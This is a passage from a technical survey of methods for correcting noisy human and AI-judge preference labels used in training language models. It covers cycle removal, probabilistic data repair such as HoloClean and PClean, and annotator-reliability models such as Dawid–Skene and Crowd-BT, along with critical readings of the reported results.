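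They also separate circulation around triangles from circulation around longer loops. Circulation around longer loops can occur without circulation around triangles only when some comparisons are missing. If most of the circulation is around triangles, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the broad ranking may be sound. In their example, diners may not agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first.

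### Finding outlying crowd votes

*HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats the circulating part as mainly noise and outliers, but Jiang and colleagues warn that cycles may be part of the preferences themselves. If the cycles do come from a few bad votes, a developer can look for the votes that best explain them.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, do this by giving each vote its own error term γ and minimizing

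½ Σ (Y − (s_i − s_j) − γ)² + λ Σ |γ|,

where Y is a single vote. The penalty λ keeps γ at zero unless the vote differs from the fitted score gap by more than λ. Lowering λ therefore gives a list of suspects, starting with the worst. An earlier method measured the share of triples without cycles, but it required every pair to have a comparison. This one also works when comparisons are missing.

On the five-response graph, least squares gives a score of 0.8 to A, 0 to B and C, and −0.4 to D and E. The vote for E over B differs from the fitted score gap by 1.4, and no other vote differs by more than 1.0, so the wrong vote is the first one to check. Refitting without it gives A through E scores of 0.8, 0.47, 0, −0.4 and −0.87, which restores the true order.

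Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, developed faster versions for crowd votes on multimedia quality. One assumes a maximum number of bad votes, K. It fits the scores, treats the K largest misfits as errors, subtracts them and fits again. On simulated and real crowd data, the new methods ranked items about as well as the penalty method. They were nearly 90 times faster when the number of bad votes was known and 8 times faster when it was not.

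The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. For ten items with one vote per pair, the condition in the proof allows one bad vote among 45. Allowing two would require at least 15 items. Most prompts in a preference dataset have far fewer than 15 responses, though the method may still work when the condition fails.

### Merging several AI judges

Two systems remove cycles from comparisons of language model responses, but the comparisons come from AI judges, not humans. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents one of them, GED (preference graph ensemble and denoise). In the paper's main test, Qwen2-72B wrote ten responses to each question, and three small models compared every pair in both orders. GED added the three graphs together, removed cycles with the greedy method, ranked each response by how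 many others could be reached from it by following arrows, and selected the top one.

This takes 270 judgements per question, which is affordable with small models but would be very expensive with people. Hu and colleagues also tried comparing only selected pairs. With half the comparisons, the average score over five benchmarks fell from 56.05 to 54.91.

| Benchmark | Merged graph | Merged graph with cycles removed |
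|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.25 | 70.73 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 30.98 | 32.44 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.29 | 75.58 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 87.17 | 88.18 |
| GAIA (questions for AI assistants) | 12.68 | 13.33 |
| Average | 54.87 | 56.05 |

Picking one of the ten responses at random gave an average of 51.29. Merging the judges' graphs therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain, and removing cycles accounted for the rest. The improvement appears on all five benchmarks, but each difference is small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its gain is between two and three problems. The results are averages of three runs and have no error bars.

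The way GED derives a ranking from the graph may also matter. Responses in a cycle can all reach one another, so counting how many responses each can reach leaves them tied. If the version without cycle removal used the same count, part of its disadvantage came from ties that another scoring rule might have broken.

Hu and colleagues also used GED to choose training examples, selecting one of eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama-2-7B's average reward-model score was 67.17 after training on these choices, compared with 66.65 after training on the longest responses and 66.14 after training on random ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing cycles.

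The paper includes a theorem about when GED recovers the true preferences. It assumes that the true graph has no cycles, that the N judges make independent errors, and that each judge reverses a true arrow with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Judges may also add arrows between responses that have no true order, but in a random direction. If every pair does have a true order, the probability of recovering all M arrows is at least

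1 − 2M exp(−N(0.5 − ε)² / 2).

For ten responses, M is 45. At a flip rate of 0.2, this bound rises above zero only with about 100 judges and reaches 95% with 167. It is not useful for the experiments, which use three judges. Those judges may also share biases, which would break the independence assumption. The theorem also assumes exact cycle removal, while the experiments use the greedy method.

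The proof shows that with enough judges, the majority is right on every pair that has a true order. If every pair has one, these majority judgments contain no cycles. In that case, the theorem supports merging judgments from many independent judges but gives no reason to think that removing cycles helps.

### Removing cycles during training

*Voting with the Graph* applies the greedy method to reinforcement learning, in a technique called topological consensus rewards (TCR). For each prompt, the model in training writes several responses and an AI judge compares every pair, with ties allowed. TCR removes cycles from these comparisons, then sets each response's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The training program rescales the rewards across each prompt's responses and makes those with higher rewards more likely.

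The paper's argument for trusting this step is that a wrong arrow usually belongs to more cycles than a right one. Suppose n responses have a true order, and the judge gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. Consider a wrong arrow between two responses that are d places apart. Each of the d − 1 responses between them completes a three-way cycle if both of its own comparisons with the pair are right, which has probability p². If the arrow is right, both of those comparisons must be wrong to complete a cycle, which has probability (1 − p)². Responses outside the gap complete a cycle with probability p(1 − p) in either case. The expected numbers of three-way cycles are therefore

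wrong arrow: (d − 1)p² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p)

right arrow: (d − 1)(1 − p)² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p).

With ten responses and an 80% chance that each comparison is correct, a wrong arrow between the best and worst responses belongs to 5.1 three-way cycles on average, while a correct arrow belongs to 0.3. Between neighbours in the ranking, both averages are 1.28. The paper says wrong arrows belong to more cycles at any distance, but counting three-way cycles can't distinguish wrong arrows from correct ones between neighbours, which are often the hardest responses to compare.

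In simulations with eight to twelve responses, 85% of the arrows that the greedy method deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all arrows. The share of deleted arrows that were wrong was 76% for eight responses and 92% for twelve. Smaller groups offer less evidence, and for four responses and a flip rate of 0.2, an exact calculation shows that only 53% of deleted arrows would be wrong, even with a minimum feedback arc set.

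The main experiments trained two models on 1,000 user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table compares TCR with using each response's win rate as its reward. It gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Benchmark | 14B model, win rate | 14B model, TCR | 8B model, win rate | 8B model, TCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
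| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 8.06 ± 0.10 | 6.89 ± 0.16 | 7.46 ± 0.08 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.10 ± 0.19 | 7.54 ± 0.34 | 6.66 ± 0.19 | 6.79 ± 0.08 |
| WritingBench | 8.44 ± 0.04 | 8.56 ± 0.05 | 8.39 ± 0.04 | 8.37 ± 0.04 |

Both models clearly improved on the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. On WritingBench, the larger model improved slightly and the smaller one did not. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the error bars overlap, and even the larger model's gain of 1.3 points falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

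Another result suggests how much of such a gap could be chance. The researchers also used HodgeRank scores as rewards for the larger model, which then scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard, a difference of 0.9 points from its result with the win rate. When the data include every pair, a response's HodgeRank score is its wins minus losses, divided by the number of responses. After rescaling, that is the same reward as the win rate, unless the two methods treat ties differently. However, TCR beat the win rate by 0.8 to 1.7 points with all four judging prompts they tried, so a small real benefit is plausible.

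Deleting a random arrow from each cycle gave a score of 51.6 on Arena-Hard, no better than leaving the cycles in, and reversing a random arrow gave 51.0. The lower score for reversal would fit the idea that a mistaken reversal does more harm than a mistaken deletion, but the 0.6-point gap is too small to confirm it.

### Why the cycle rates are so different

Hu and colleagues found cycles in 64% of HumanEval graphs and 38% of MATH graphs with GPT-4o as the judge. *Voting with the Graph* reports cycles in 5% to 9% of groups, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures don't show that the newer judges are more consistent, though they may be.

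Both papers count groups that contain at least one cycle, but their groups differ in size. Ten responses form 120 triples, while four responses form only four. If a judge compares every pair and flips each answer independently 2% of the time, 6% of four-response groups and 52% of ten-response groups will contain a cycle. At a flip rate of 3%, the figures are 9% and 66%. Group size alone could therefore explain most of the difference.

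The responses differed too. Hu and colleagues used ten answers from a single model, Llama3-70B, so their quality was probably similar. The four-response groups came from RewardBench 2, a test of reward models that combines one preferred response with three rejected ones.

Ties also lower the cycle rate, because a tie produces no arrow. A judge that always declared a tie would never produce a cycle. *Voting with the Graph* tested Qwen3-32B as a judge with two nearly identical prompts. With instructions to find a winner whenever possible, 5.7% of groups had cycles. With instructions to declare a tie if in doubt, the rate fell to 2.3%, but accuracy fell from 82.0% to 76.8%.

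## Probabilistic repair: inferring the label that was meant

Removing cycles cannot correct the label of a prompt with only one pair of responses and one vote. But anyone who reads the two responses in the dog record can see that its label is probably wrong. Probabilistic repair tries to use this kind of knowledge. It treats each stored value as noisy evidence of a true value, combines it with any other evidence, and computes the probability of each possible true value.

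### How HoloClean repairs a table

Rekatsinas, Chu and colleagues (2017) argue for this approach in *HoloClean* using four rows from Chicago's food inspection records. All four describe the same restaurant at the same address, but two give the zip code 60608 and two give 60609. One row also misspells the city as "Cicago" and has "Johnnyo's" in a name column where the others have "John Veliotis Sr."

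A constraint requires rows with the same name to share a zip code. Three rows have the same name, and two of those have the wrong zip code, so the smallest change is to make the third one wrong as well. A directory of Chicago addresses supplies the right zip code but contains no restaurant names. Statistics on which values usually appear together correct the name and the city but leave the zip codes alone. HoloClean is a program that weighs all this evidence together:

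1. **Find suspect cells.** The user can choose any detection method. In the main tests, HoloClean flagged cells involved in broken constraints and took the rest to be correct.
2. **List candidate values.** A zip code becomes a candidate if it appears in a large enough share of the rows that match another value in this row, such as the address. A stricter cutoff saves time but can exclude the right answer. On the food data, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the share of errors fixed from 77% to 36%.
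3. **Turn the evidence into weighted factors.** There are factors for values that occur together, for matches with an outside directory, for broken constraints, and for keeping the recorded value. If the table lists the source of each row, that becomes a factor too.
4. **Learn the weights** from the cells that the first step took to be correct.
5. **Compute a probability for each candidate**, and choose the likeliest one for each cell.

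The factors combine in the formula

P(T) = (1/Z) exp( Σ θ_k h_k(T) ),

where T is one way of filling in all the cells, each h_k is +1 or −1 depending on whether T agrees with factor k, θ_k is that factor's weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An infinite weight on a constraint makes it an absolute rule, and a finite weight makes it a soft constraint.

Considering every combination of values takes too long for large tables. HoloClean therefore has a faster version that repairs one cell at a time and holds the others at their recorded values. This version also made better repairs on the food data. Rekatsinas and colleagues suggest this is because most recorded values were already correct.

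They compared it with three other systems. Holistic is the constraint-based method by Chu and colleagues, KATARA relies on outside directories, and SCARE relies on statistics. Each entry in the table shows precision, the percentage of changes that were correct, followed by recall, the percentage of errors fixed.

| Dataset | Rows | HoloClean | Holistic | KATARA | SCARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
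| Hospital | 1,000 | 100 / 71 | 52 / 38 | 98 / 24 | 67 / 53 |
| Flights | 2,377 | 89 / 67 | 0 / 0 | not applicable | 57 / 6 |
| Food inspections | 339,908 | 77 / 80 | 14 / 68 | 100 / 31 | unfinished after three days |
| Physicians | 2,071,849 | 93 / 88 | 52 / 50 | no repairs | unfinished after three days |

HoloClean's precision averages about 90% and its recall about 76%. The recall figures for the two larger datasets are less certain because nobody had a correct version of those tables. The researchers instead checked 2,000 and 2,500 cells by hand, choosing them from cells that the other systems' detectors had flagged, so the count leaves out errors that none of those detectors flagged.

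HoloClean's probabilities are useful but imperfect. Corrections with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 were wrong 24% of the time, which is within the 20–30% those probabilities imply. Corrections between 0.5 and 0.6 were wrong 58% of the time, so a user would have done better to reject them.

### Separating the truth from the errors

De Sa, Ilyas and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Framework for Probabilistic Unclean Databases*, put the idea on a firmer footing. Three of them had worked on HoloClean. Their framework has two parts. An intention model gives a probability P(I) to each possible clean table I, and a realization model gives the probability P(J | I) that errors turn I into the recorded table J. By Bayes' rule,

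P(I | J) ∝ P(I) × P(J | I).

The best repair is the clean table with the highest probability. Soft constraints belong to the intention model, where each violation multiplies the table's probability by exp(−w), for some weight w.

Minimal repair is a special case of probabilistic repair. De Sa and colleagues prove that if the constraints have large enough weights, and the columns are independent apart from the constraints, the most likely clean table is a repair with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for each value depends on how plausible the value is and how easily errors could have turned it into the recorded one. With no other evidence about a preference label, flipping it adds log((1 − ε) / ε) more to the total than keeping it. Each vote had the same weight in the derivation of the Kemeny ranking.

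The developer also has to learn the two models from data. If the data includes dirty tables paired with their clean versions, the learning problem has no false optima where training could get stuck. De Sa and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for learning the intention model from dirty tables alone, if errors are rare enough. A flip rate near 0.2 may be too high for this second guarantee to hold.

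### Writing both models as a program

Lew, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) present PClean, a programming language for describing how the true data arise and how errors enter. Their programs are less than 50 lines long. The program for Medicare's list of physicians states that each doctor attended a school, each practice is in a city, and a practice may have its own misspelling of the city's name. PClean then infers the doctors, schools and practices behind the rows, adding one row at a time and later revising earlier inferences.

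In that list, 152 rows place a practice in "Abington, MD" and only 42 have the correct spelling, Abingdon. A majority vote would choose the wrong spelling. But all 152 rows share one practice address, so PClean can treat them as a single mistake copied 152 times.

The program for flight times learns a separate error rate for each website and assumes that an airline's own site is almost always right about its flights. The next table compares PClean's F1 scores with those of HoloClean and NADEEF, a rule-based system. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

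| Dataset | PClean | HoloClean, newer version | HoloClean, original | NADEEF with hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Hospital | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Rents | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

These scores depend heavily on the information each system is given. Rekatsinas and colleagues had reported 0.76 for HoloClean on Flights when it could use the source of each row. NADEEF scored 0.07 on Flights until Lew and colleagues added a rule favouring the airline's own website, which raised its score to match PClean's.

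On the full Medicare list of 2.2 million rows, PClean ran for under eight hours on a laptop and changed 8,245 values, 96.5% of them correctly. It also filled in about 1.5 million blanks. The researchers checked 100 of these and found that 90 were right. They don't report how many errors PClean missed.

### The same model for preference records

A literature search turns up no use of HoloClean on preference labels, and PClean has no known use on them either. But the model is easy to write down, and researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

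The intention model has three parts:

- Each response has a hidden score s, which depends partly on features such as its length and whether its facts are correct.
- An annotator means to choose A over B with probability σ(s_A − s_B), as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- Each cycle in one annotator's intended labels multiplies their probability by exp(−w). This is soft transitivity.

The realization model then flips each intended label with probability ε. If t stands for the intended labels, r for the recorded ones and T for the time spent on each, then

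P(s, t | r, T) ∝ P(s | features) × P(t | s) × exp(−w × cycles in t) × P(r | t) × P(T | s).

**Soft transitivity.** Suppose one annotator's records form a three-way cycle, ε is 0.2, and nothing is known about the responses. The chance of recording this cycle is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the annotator meant it, and 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128 if they meant a particular ranking that differs from it in one label. The penalty for a cycle multiplies the first figure by exp(−w). The most likely explanation is therefore that the annotator meant the cycle if w is below log 4 (about 1.4), and that one label was flipped if w is higher.

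The developer can't tell from this which label to flip. As in the earlier example of an isolated cycle, each label is still 60% likely to be right, so a program that picks the likeliest value for each label separately, as HoloClean does for cells, would keep all three and leave the cycle in place. HoloClean's faster version could do worse, because it would test each label against the recorded values of the other two. Flipping any one label breaks the cycle, so with a large enough weight on the constraint, it would flip all three and produce a cycle in the opposite direction.

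**The flip process.** The flip rate can be the same for every record, or it can vary by annotator or by record. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) predict the rate for each record from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the model's implicit rewards for them. They assume that annotators make more mistakes on long or difficult text. Their method alternates between estimating the flip rates and training the language model. It ignores a record whose estimated flip rate is 0.5 and trains towards the opposite label if the rate is higher.

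Flips are hard to distinguish from close calls. If 80% of annotators choose A, they may all prefer A and a fifth of them slipped, or nobody slipped and the scores are only 1.4 points apart. The developer can't tell which from votes on that pair alone, and needs many votes on pairs where one response is far better. If a fifth of annotators still choose the worse response there, slips are the more likely explanation.

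**Time spent.** Psychologists often describe choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for two options builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold for one of them. Evidence builds up faster when the options' scores are further apart. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies a version of this model to preference data and notes that it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model without the response times. That paper assumes that all annotators share the same scores, whereas *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) allows each annotator to have their own.

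In the simplest version of the model, annotators take about 35% less time, on average, to decide a pair on which the better response wins 95% of the time than one on which it wins 70% of the time. A fast answer is therefore a sign of a strong preference, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this signal to train reward models. But a very fast answer can also mean that the annotator didn't read the responses. Reading long responses may take much longer than deciding between them, so the model has to account for reading time separately. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that ordinary time stamps are often enough to recover response times, but Anthropic-HH doesn't include them.

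### When to flip a label

Suppose all the evidence apart from one label gives response A a probability p of being better than B, and the record says that B won. If A is better, the record is a flip, which has probability ε. If B is better, the record is correct, which has probability 1 − ε. Therefore

P(A is better | the record says B) = pε / [pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)].

With ε = 0.2 and p = 0.7, this is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.37. The other evidence favoured A, but once the label is taken into account, B is more likely to be better, so the label stands. With p = 0.9, it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69, so a flip is favoured. The two possibilities are equally likely when p = 1 − ε, which here is 0.8, so a flip is favoured only when the other evidence is more reliable than the annotator.

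The table shows the probability that A is better after a record in favour of B.

| Probability from other evidence | Flip rate 0.05 | Flip rate 0.2 | Flip rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The answer depends heavily on the flip rate, which developers rarely know well. If the evidence puts the probability of A at 0.9 and the recorded label is B, a developer who assumes a flip rate of 0.2 will change the label to A, and one who assumes 0.05 will keep B. A second vote matters as much. At a flip rate of 0.2, each independent vote for B divides the odds in favour of A by four. Two such votes reduce the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.36, so the developer keeps both labels.

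A reward model can supply the other evidence, but it should not have been trained on the record in question, or the same label counts twice. It also learns to predict what annotators record, including their mistakes. If the flip rate is 0.2 and A has a 0.8 chance of being better, a well-calibrated reward model will predict that an annotator chooses A only 68% of the time. The threshold for flipping is therefore 0.68 in the reward model's predictions.

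*RLTHF* (2025) uses a much lower cutoff, 0.5. It trained a reward model on all the original labels and flipped every label where the model scored the rejected response higher, by any margin. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. A cutoff of 0.5 makes sense if the labels carry no information of their own, or if the reward model has already given each label its full weight. A model trained on many thousands of records is unlikely to give any single one that much weight. Language models trained on the flipped labels did improve more than those trained on the originals, so the flips may have corrected more errors than they created. One of the methods that Yeh and Li tested instead averages eight reward models trained on the dataset and flips a fixed percentage of records, those where the preferred response has the smallest lead or the largest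 deficit. The developer has to choose this percentage, which takes the place of the flip rate.

### Using the probability without flipping

At a posterior probability of 0.69, flipping the label still leaves a 31% chance of being wrong. A developer can instead train on both labels, giving the flipped one a weight of 0.69 and the original 0.31. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the formula above, taking p from the language model being trained and estimating the flip rate during training. With MultiPref's human judgements as training data, the method raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8%.

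Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true flip rate if the language model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. This is a strong assumption, because a developer with such a model would have little need for the labels. They also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, that neither response is clearly better. The method compares each record's DPO margin with a running average over recent records. If the margin is well above the average, most of the label's weight goes to "clean"; if it is well below, most goes to "flip"; and if it is near the average, "tie" gets a larger share. Training then reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages a strong preference, in proportion to the three weights.

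To test this, Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset. A randomly chosen flipped record had a higher "flip" weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A developer would want a much higher figure before correcting records permanently. The researchers also note that the weights aren't probabilities. When they flipped 5% of the labels, the "flip" weights added up to 26.5% of the total. Some of that may reflect errors already in the data, but the method judges each margin against the average, so some records will look suspicious even if every label is right.

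Reversing labels seemed to help. On four benchmarks, a small model trained with the full method beat one trained with ordinary DPO 59% of the time on average. The win rate was 52% without the "flip" option and 58% without the "tie" option. The researchers chose these four benchmarks because they showed the clearest differences, and a reward model judged the responses.

### What tables have that preferences lack

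Lew and colleagues could check a city's spelling, and Rekatsinas and colleagues could look up a zip code, but a preference label usually has no outside answer to check against. A developer can ask more people, but the three people who re-judged Anthropic-HH agreed with one another only moderately. This difficulty affects *RLTHF*, which used its flipped labels as the ground truth for all its other experiments. Any later comparison with those labels partly measures agreement with the reward model that produced them.

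Tables also often repeat information. Each hospital in the Hospital dataset appears in many rows, so a misspelled name in one row stands out against the others. Anthropic-HH, however, has one judgement per pair and usually one pair per prompt. If a developer gave it to HoloClean with the rules against reversals and cycles, the first step would flag almost nothing. HoloClean would then treat nearly every label as correct and learn its weights from them, including the mistaken ones.

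The features of the responses can partly make up for the lack of repeated judgments. In thousands of other records, people prefer useful advice to nonsense, which is evidence about the dog record even though nobody judged that pair twice. This reasoning fails when annotators share a bias. If they often prefer a longer answer that is wrong, the model may "correct" the labels of the few who chose the short, accurate one.

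PClean overcame a similar majority in the Abington case because the 152 wrong rows shared an address and its program allowed for errors at the level of a practice. A developer could likewise assume a higher flip rate for records in which the longer response won. The method by Xu, Ye and colleagues cannot represent this, because its estimated flip rate is the same whichever response the record marks as preferred. The developer would also have to know about the bias beforehand, because the records alone do not show whether the annotators were misled by length or wanted the extra detail.

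## Modelling the annotators instead of correcting the labels

A developer can seldom tell whether a single label is wrong, but most annotators supply many labels. MultiPref contains 41,844 judgements from 227 people, an average of about 184 each. If someone clicks at random, misreads the instructions or lies, the effects will show up across many of their judgements.

Many labelling errors have causes specific to the annotator, so a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is instead of deciding which labels are wrong. The estimate applies to every label that person gave, even on pairs that nobody else judged. All labels stay as recorded, but those from unreliable annotators count for less.

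### Outvoted but probably right

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. They make their errors independently, and before anyone votes, responses A and B are equally likely to be better. The first annotator prefers A, and the other two prefer B. The probability of these votes is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better, and

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better.

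A is therefore better with probability 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8, although the majority chose B. Six of the weaker annotators would all have to vote for B to outweigh the first annotator's vote for A. Over many pairs, the majority vote of these three people is right 79% of the time, which is less often than the best annotator alone.

### Learning who is reliable without an answer key

The example assumes that the developer knows each annotator's accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates from the labels alone. They studied errors in patient records, where the true answer was often unavailable.

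In their model, each item has one true answer t, which occurs with frequency π_t. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix C_j, whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that the annotator records k when the truth is t. For a choice between two responses, the matrix can represent a habit of picking whichever response comes first. Once the true answer is fixed, the annotators' errors are independent. The expectation-maximization (EM) loop then works as follows:

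1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator recorded each answer. This gives the confusion matrices and the frequencies π_t.
3. Use them to recalculate the probability of each answer: P(t | votes) ∝ π_t × Π_j C_j(t, y_j), where y_j is annotator j's vote.
4. Return to step 2, using the probabilities as fractional counts, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

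With unlimited pairs from the three annotators above, majority voting gives first estimates of 82%, 76% and 76% for their accuracies. Under these estimates, when the two weaker annotators outvote the first, the first still has only a 31% chance of being right. That figure rises with each round, passes 50% on the sixth and then climbs slowly towards the correct 80%. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", though it can also converge on a solution that is only locally the best.

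The loop can work without an answer key because accurate people agree with one another more often. The first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while those two agree with each other on 52%. Annotators i and j agree with probability (1 + x_i x_j) / 2, where x = 2a − 1 for an annotator with accuracy a. The three agreement rates give three equations, and the solution is x = 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, or accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Two annotators would give only one equation for two unknowns.

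Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% fit the same agreement rates equally well, so the developer has to assume that annotators are generally better than chance. The method can also need many shared pairs. With 1,000, the standard error of the 52% agreement rate is 1.6 percentage points, nearly as large as that rate's distance from 50%.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the Dawid–Skene model on simulated yes-or-no labels. When annotators missed true matches more often than they raised false alarms, the model recovered 88.1% of the correct answers from three votes per item. Majority voting and voting weighted by each annotator's overall accuracy both recovered 79.4%. Dawid–Skene did better because it estimates a separate error rate for each of the two answers. In preference data, these rates could capture a bias towards the response shown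 first, if the dataset records the order.

### Crowd-BT

Dawid–Skene treats each pair as a separate question, so votes for A over B and B over C reveal nothing about A and C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, connected the pairs by adding annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. In their method, Crowd-BT, the probability that annotator k prefers response i to response j is

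P(k prefers i to j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i),

where s_i and s_j are the responses' scores and η_k is the probability that the annotator reports the true preference. At η_k = 0.5, the formula always gives 0.5, so that person's labels have no effect on the scores. Below 0.5, each label counts as evidence for the opposite preference.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who ranked 100 items, with ten votes on each of 400 pairs. The table shows the percentage of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

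| Average annotator accuracy | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming at first that everyone is perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from a test on five trusted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| 67% | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 50% | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 33% | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |
| 17% | 14.4 | 12.2 | 87.8 |

When most annotators are worse than chance, Crowd-BT can produce almost exactly the reverse of the true ranking. Reversing all the scores and replacing every η_k with 1 − η_k leaves the formula unchanged, so it is impossible to tell the true ranking from its reverse using the votes alone. Five trusted labels were enough to resolve this ambiguity.

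The simulations also show that Crowd-BT doesn't need several votes on the same pair. With 4,000 votes in total, it ordered 94.6% of pairs correctly when each vote covered a different pair, and 80.3% when 200 pairs received 20 votes each. Each item must still appear in several comparisons.

The gain was smaller on real judgements of which text was harder to read. Crowd-BT scored 69.8%, compared with 68.2% for Bradley–Terry and 66.9% for Bradley–Terry fitted to majority labels. Chen and colleagues note that these annotators were already relatively good.

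*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models annotator k as preferring response i to j with probability σ(β_k(s_i − s_j)), where β_k is the annotator's reliability. The error rate falls towards zero as the gap between the responses grows, so the model suits people who have trouble telling similar responses apart. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with η = 0.9 still chooses the worse of two very different responses 10% of the time, which better describes someone who misclicks.

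The newer method scored 79.2% on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, and Bradley–Terry scored 79.0%. The people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed easy checks, which left little room for improvement. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers and adversaries, making up as much as 44% of the workforce, Bradley–Terry's results fell substantially, while those of the methods that model competence fell much less.

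### RE-PO: one reliability, or one per person

Cao and colleagues presented RE-PO at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. It uses Crowd-BT's formula, but the language model being trained supplies the probability that one response is better than the other. Evidence from one prompt can therefore carry over to another, and each pair needs only one vote. RE-PO sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct, and in practice updates this average gradually during training.

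In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues treated every label as the work of a single virtual annotator, because the datasets, built from UltraFeedback prompts, don't identify the annotators. They added RE-PO to DPO and three related training objectives, and compared it with label smoothing, which trains on slightly less certain labels. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

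| Objective | Mistral-7B, standard | Mistral-7B, smoothing | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, smoothing | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard objective in all eight comparisons and beat label smoothing in six. With DPO, it also beat two noise-robust losses, rDPO and Hölder-DPO, on both models. But the largest gain, 7.0 points for DPO on Mistral-7B, depends on a starting value of 0.9 for reliability. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the gain is between 2.4 and 2.9 points. The main experiments used 0.9, which gave the best length-adjusted score on this benchmark.

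MultiPref does identify its annotators, and RE-PO estimated a separate reliability for each of the 227. In that run, described in the previous section, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate by 4.4 points over ordinary DPO. With a different AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the gain was 4.1 points. Comparing these results with a version of RE-PO that gave every annotator the same reliability would show how much the separate estimates contributed.

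In a controlled test, Cao and colleagues made two copies of a dataset to represent two annotators and added increasing amounts of noise to one copy. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. This is good evidence that the method can find a careless annotator, but because the noise was random, the test doesn't show whether the method can distinguish carelessness from unusual taste.

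### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues presented Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. RGPO applies Dawid–Skene before training, with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. Unlike RE-PO, it uses only the votes in this step, not the text of the responses.

RGPO replaces each pair's votes with the most probable answer and drops the pair if that answer is a tie. It then weights each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. Under the published formula's default setting, a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets a weight of 0.51 and a 5–0 vote gets 0.88.

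Huang and colleagues compared this with majority-style labels under three training objectives. Each entry below shows the score without RGPO, then with it.

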